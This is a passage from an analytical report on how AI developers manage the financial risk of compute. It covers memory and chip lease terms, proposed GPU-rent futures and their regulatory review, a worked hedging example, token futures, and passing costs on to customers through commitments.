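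Purchases of memory chips are harder to delay. Suppliers can choose their customers, and they want multi-year commitments, usually with deposits or financial guarantees. Micron has agreements of roughly five years that cover at least $100 billion of revenue. By April, Sandisk had at least $42 billion of commitments from three customers. Samsung has indicated that up to 70% of its capacity may go to customers with long-term contracts. Meta has nearly $11 billion of cash that it can't use freely until it meets purchase obligations between 2028 and 2030. Bryant suspects that memory is the reason, though Meta hasn't confirmed it.

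This matters to developers because a supplier that has already committed to buy the memory has less reason to let its customers cancel.

### Flexible contract terms

Some of the possible clauses are already in Anthropic's contracts, and others are only proposals.

| Term | Status | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A mix of long and short contracts | Anthropic has both | Short contracts cost more |
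| Leaving on notice | In the SpaceXAI agreements | The supplier can leave too |
| Cancelling undelivered blocks | In the Microsoft contract | None once the machines arrive, because the right has ended |
| Several chip families | Anthropic uses four | Engineers must adapt the software to each |
| Reselling spare capacity | Varies by contract | Resale prices are low in a slump |
| Price linked to a rental index | Proposed | The price can rise |
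| Swapping in newer chips; reopening the price | Not known from AI contracts | Higher rent from the start |

Outsiders can't rule out the clauses in the last row, because Anthropic blacked out many commercial terms in the contracts it published.

The GB300 prices that Nishball and colleagues reported, $4.00 per chip-hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract, show what mixing contract lengths costs. A developer that needs 100,000 chips and rents 40,000 of them a year at a time would pay about $960 million more in the first year than if it rented them all for six years. If its demand then fell by 40%, it could let the one-year contracts expire and save $1.4 billion for each year those chips would have sat idle. The extra cost should shrink each year if one-year rents fall, as owners seem to expect.

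A right to swap chips moves the risk of obsolescence back to the owner, who will charge for it. For example, a developer might lease a chip for five years at $2.50 an hour while market rents fall 25% a year. If the developer returns the chip after three years, the owner can rent it out for only $1.05 an hour in the fourth year and $0.79 in the fifth, about $27,700 less than the original lease would have brought in. To recover that during the first three years, the owner would need to charge about $1.05 (42%) more an hour. An owner who thought rents would probably not fall that fast would charge less.

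The consultancy BCG recommends linking long contracts to a rental index, as oil buyers do when they agree to pay the month's average Brent price plus a fixed amount. The buyer secures the quantity, and the price moves with the market. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $0.30 per chip-hour above an index that starts at $2.20, instead of a fixed $2.50. If the index falls by 25% a year, five years cost $71,900 per chip instead of $109,500. If it rises by 10% a year, they cost $130,800.

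BCG expects owners to be able to raise long-term finance against indexed rents, but lenders may be wary of them. In the earlier example of a neocloud's loan, a fall in rent of about 18% left too little cash to cover the debt payments. A minimum price would reassure the lender, but the developer would overpay if market rents fell below it. Owners also have little need to offer indexed rents now, since BCG puts data-centre vacancy at 1% and says customers have already committed to about 92% of new capacity.

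Using several chip families protects a developer if one supplier is late or one design falls behind, but not if the developer has too few customers.

### Futures on chip rents

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later month, and traders can buy or sell it on an exchange. The exchange operator CME Group plans two for compute, one tracking the rent of an H100 and the other the rent of a B200, using Silicon Data's indexes. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, the average number of hours in a month, so a one-cent change in the hourly price is worth $7.30. Contracts would cover each of the next 36 months. The two sides would settle the difference in cash, without delivering any computing.

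Nodal Exchange (2026), which specialises in electricity futures, announced a competing plan with the data company Compute Desk. The contracts would also settle in cash, against daily indexes that blend different rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts* describes a third plan, in which Intercontinental Exchange would use Ornn's index of spot prices.

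CME wanted to start trading compute futures on October 5, 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, extended its review to November 9 because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). 金融界's November report, which draws on the Financial Times and The Information, says CME agreed on November 4 to wait another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. CME therefore can't start trading before early 2027, and if the CFTC accepts the condition, Nodal will miss its 2026 target.

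CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has questioned the length of the review when the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*).

The CFTC has good reasons to move slowly. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), it observed that companies negotiate most prices privately, that prices vary widely by provider and region, and that a few dominant companies might be able to influence an index. It had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

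Andrawes Bahou, Compute Desk's chief executive, warned that indexes based on on-demand and short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because there are few trades and moving the price is cheap. He sells a rival index, but the objection is sound. The index companies also have ties to likely traders. Anthropic backs Compute Desk, and the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data (CME Group, 2026) and plans to trade the Silicon Data contracts.

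### A small hedge

Suppose a developer leases 1,000 H100s at a fixed $3.00 an hour and expects to need only half of them in December 2027. It plans to sublet the other 500 but worries that rents will fall. It sells 500 contracts for that month, covering 365,000 GPU-hours, at an illustrative price of $2.60 an hour. Leasing those 500 chips costs it $1,095,000 for the month.

| Index in December 2027 | Rent from subletting | Gain or loss on futures | Result with the hedge | Result without it |
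|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | $657,000 | $292,000 gain | $146,000 loss | $438,000 loss |
| $2.60 | $949,000 | none | $146,000 loss | $146,000 loss |
| $3.40 | $1,241,000 | $292,000 loss | $146,000 loss | $146,000 gain |

With the hedge, the developer's result is the same whatever happens to rents. CME's fees would be less than $7 a contract, so the main drawback is giving up the gain if rents rise. The developer still loses $146,000 because traders already expected rents to fall below $3.00, and a hedge protects only against a larger fall than that.

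The same method can make a fixed-price lease behave like an indexed one. If a developer sells futures against the chips it is using, it receives cash when rents fall, which offsets the above-market rent on its lease.

### Where the hedge fails

Three years of futures contracts don't cover a five-year lease, especially one that starts a year or more after signing. If the chips arrive in 12 to 18 months, then on the day it signs the developer can hedge only the first 18 to 24 of its 60 monthly payments. It can sell futures for later months as the exchange lists them, but if rents have dropped by then, the futures price will have dropped too.

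The hedge can also strain a developer's cash. Exchanges collect losses on futures as prices move, long before the contracts expire. A developer that hedged 100,000 chips for 24 months would have to pay about $1.75 billion if the futures price rose by a dollar per chip-hour. The gain on its lease would come later, as it used the chips at below-market rates.

There may not be enough buyers for compute futures, either. Covering 325,000 chips, the size of Anthropic's original SpaceX deal, for 36 months would take 11.7 million contracts. Neoclouds and their lenders would also want to sell futures, because they lose when rents fall. The natural buyers are companies that will need more compute later, at times including Anthropic, and traders, who would want a discount for taking the risk.

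The chips in the index will also age. Leases that start in 2028 will mostly be for chips newer than the H100 and B200, and Anthropic's largest chip lease is for Google's TPUs, which neither contract covers. Rents for different chips don't move together closely enough for a contract on one to hedge another well. Between May and November 2026, H100 rents rose by about $0.46 an hour on Silicon Data's index, while B200 rents rose by about $1.50, or 28%. One H100 contract per B200 would have offset less than a third of the B200 increase.

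Using specifications to convert other chips into H100 equivalents is unreliable. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chip's specifications don't establish how much computing it delivers, because connections between chips, heat and faults all reduce it. Their measured rating for AMD's MI300X differed from its specification-based rating by 74%. They are promoting their own unit of measurement, but the problem affects anyone hedging a fleet of different chips. CME's final design avoids it by pricing an hour on one named chip.

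The most serious problem is that a developer can lose its customers while chip rents rise. Suppose a competitor releases a better model, leaving the developer in the example with 500 idle chips that its lease doesn't let it sublet. The competitor's growth helps push the index to $3.40. That month, the developer pays $1,095,000 for the idle chips and loses another $292,000 on its futures hedge. Something like this could have happened to OpenAI in autumn 2026, when its annualised revenue was flat and rents were well above their spring level. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's founder, has said that futures can separate the risk of market prices from a company's own business risk, but can't fix weak demand or poor investment decisions.

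Lenders and neoclouds may therefore benefit more than developers. BCG estimates that reliable futures prices would save data-centre owners about $26 billion a year in interest, assuming lenders respond by charging them less.

### Futures on tokens

Futures on the price of tokens would be closer to what a developer sells. Xing proposed such a contract, mainly for companies that buy tokens. In Xing's simulations of a surge in demand for AI applications, the contract reduced the volatility of these companies' computing costs by 62% to 78%.

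Those results depend on the model's assumption that prices jump around and then return to an average level. Futures contracts usually need prices volatile enough to worry people, and Xing concedes that the token market only partly meets this condition because prices have mostly fallen. Buyers have little to insure against when their costs fall every year. Xing expects larger swings after 2027, when demand from robots and other autonomous systems may grow faster than companies can build data centres.

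The idea has since had some support, though not in direct reply to Xing. The CFTC's request for comment mentions tokens as a possible basis for a contract, and the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, urged the regulator in October to allow such contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

Developers might be keen to sell such contracts, since they lose when token prices fall, but they would need buyers who worry about prices rising. Even then, the contract would protect only against falling prices, so a developer whose customers left for a better model at the same price would get nothing from it. Xing also treats tokens from models of similar ability as interchangeable, which is hard to reconcile with customers' strong preferences for some models.

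### Passing the risk to customers

Anthropic has already passed some of its costs on to customers. BCG reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began moving business customers from flat subscriptions to $20 per user plus a charge for each token. OpenAI made a similar change to its coding tool, Codex. Heavy users now pay for the compute they use, but the developer earns less from a customer in a quiet month, when a flat subscription would have brought in the same amount as usual.

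A developer can protect its revenue in quiet months by offering customers a discount for committing to a minimum spend over several years. Suppose a customer uses $10 million of tokens a year at today's prices, and the developer offers 20% off for a three-year commitment at a fixed price. The customer would pay $24 million. If list prices fell by 10% a year, it would have paid $27.1 million without the contract, so the commitment would save it money. If list prices halved each year, it would have paid only $17.5 million without the contract, and it would need a discount of about 42% to break even. Customers have seen prices for a given level of ability fall by more than half in a year.

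A minimum purchase set in dollars, with a price per token that can fall, is easier for customers to accept. If the price falls, the customer gets more tokens for the same money and loses only if it can't use them. The developer keeps its revenue but may need much more compute to earn it.

Customers resist partly because of price, but many also share Levine's worry that another developer will take the lead. BCG advises customers to know their alternatives before they commit, and to avoid "sleepwalking into pricing that is detached from the underlying costs". Some have already paid for capacity they didn't need. BCG cites a Cast.AI finding that businesses use as little as 5% of some GPU clusters they rent or own.

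Even if customers committed to minimum payments equal to half of Anthropic's usage-based revenue at October's pace, they would owe it about $32 billion a year. That is a little over a quarter of the average yearly cost of Anthropic's own compute contracts from late 2027 to the end of 2030.
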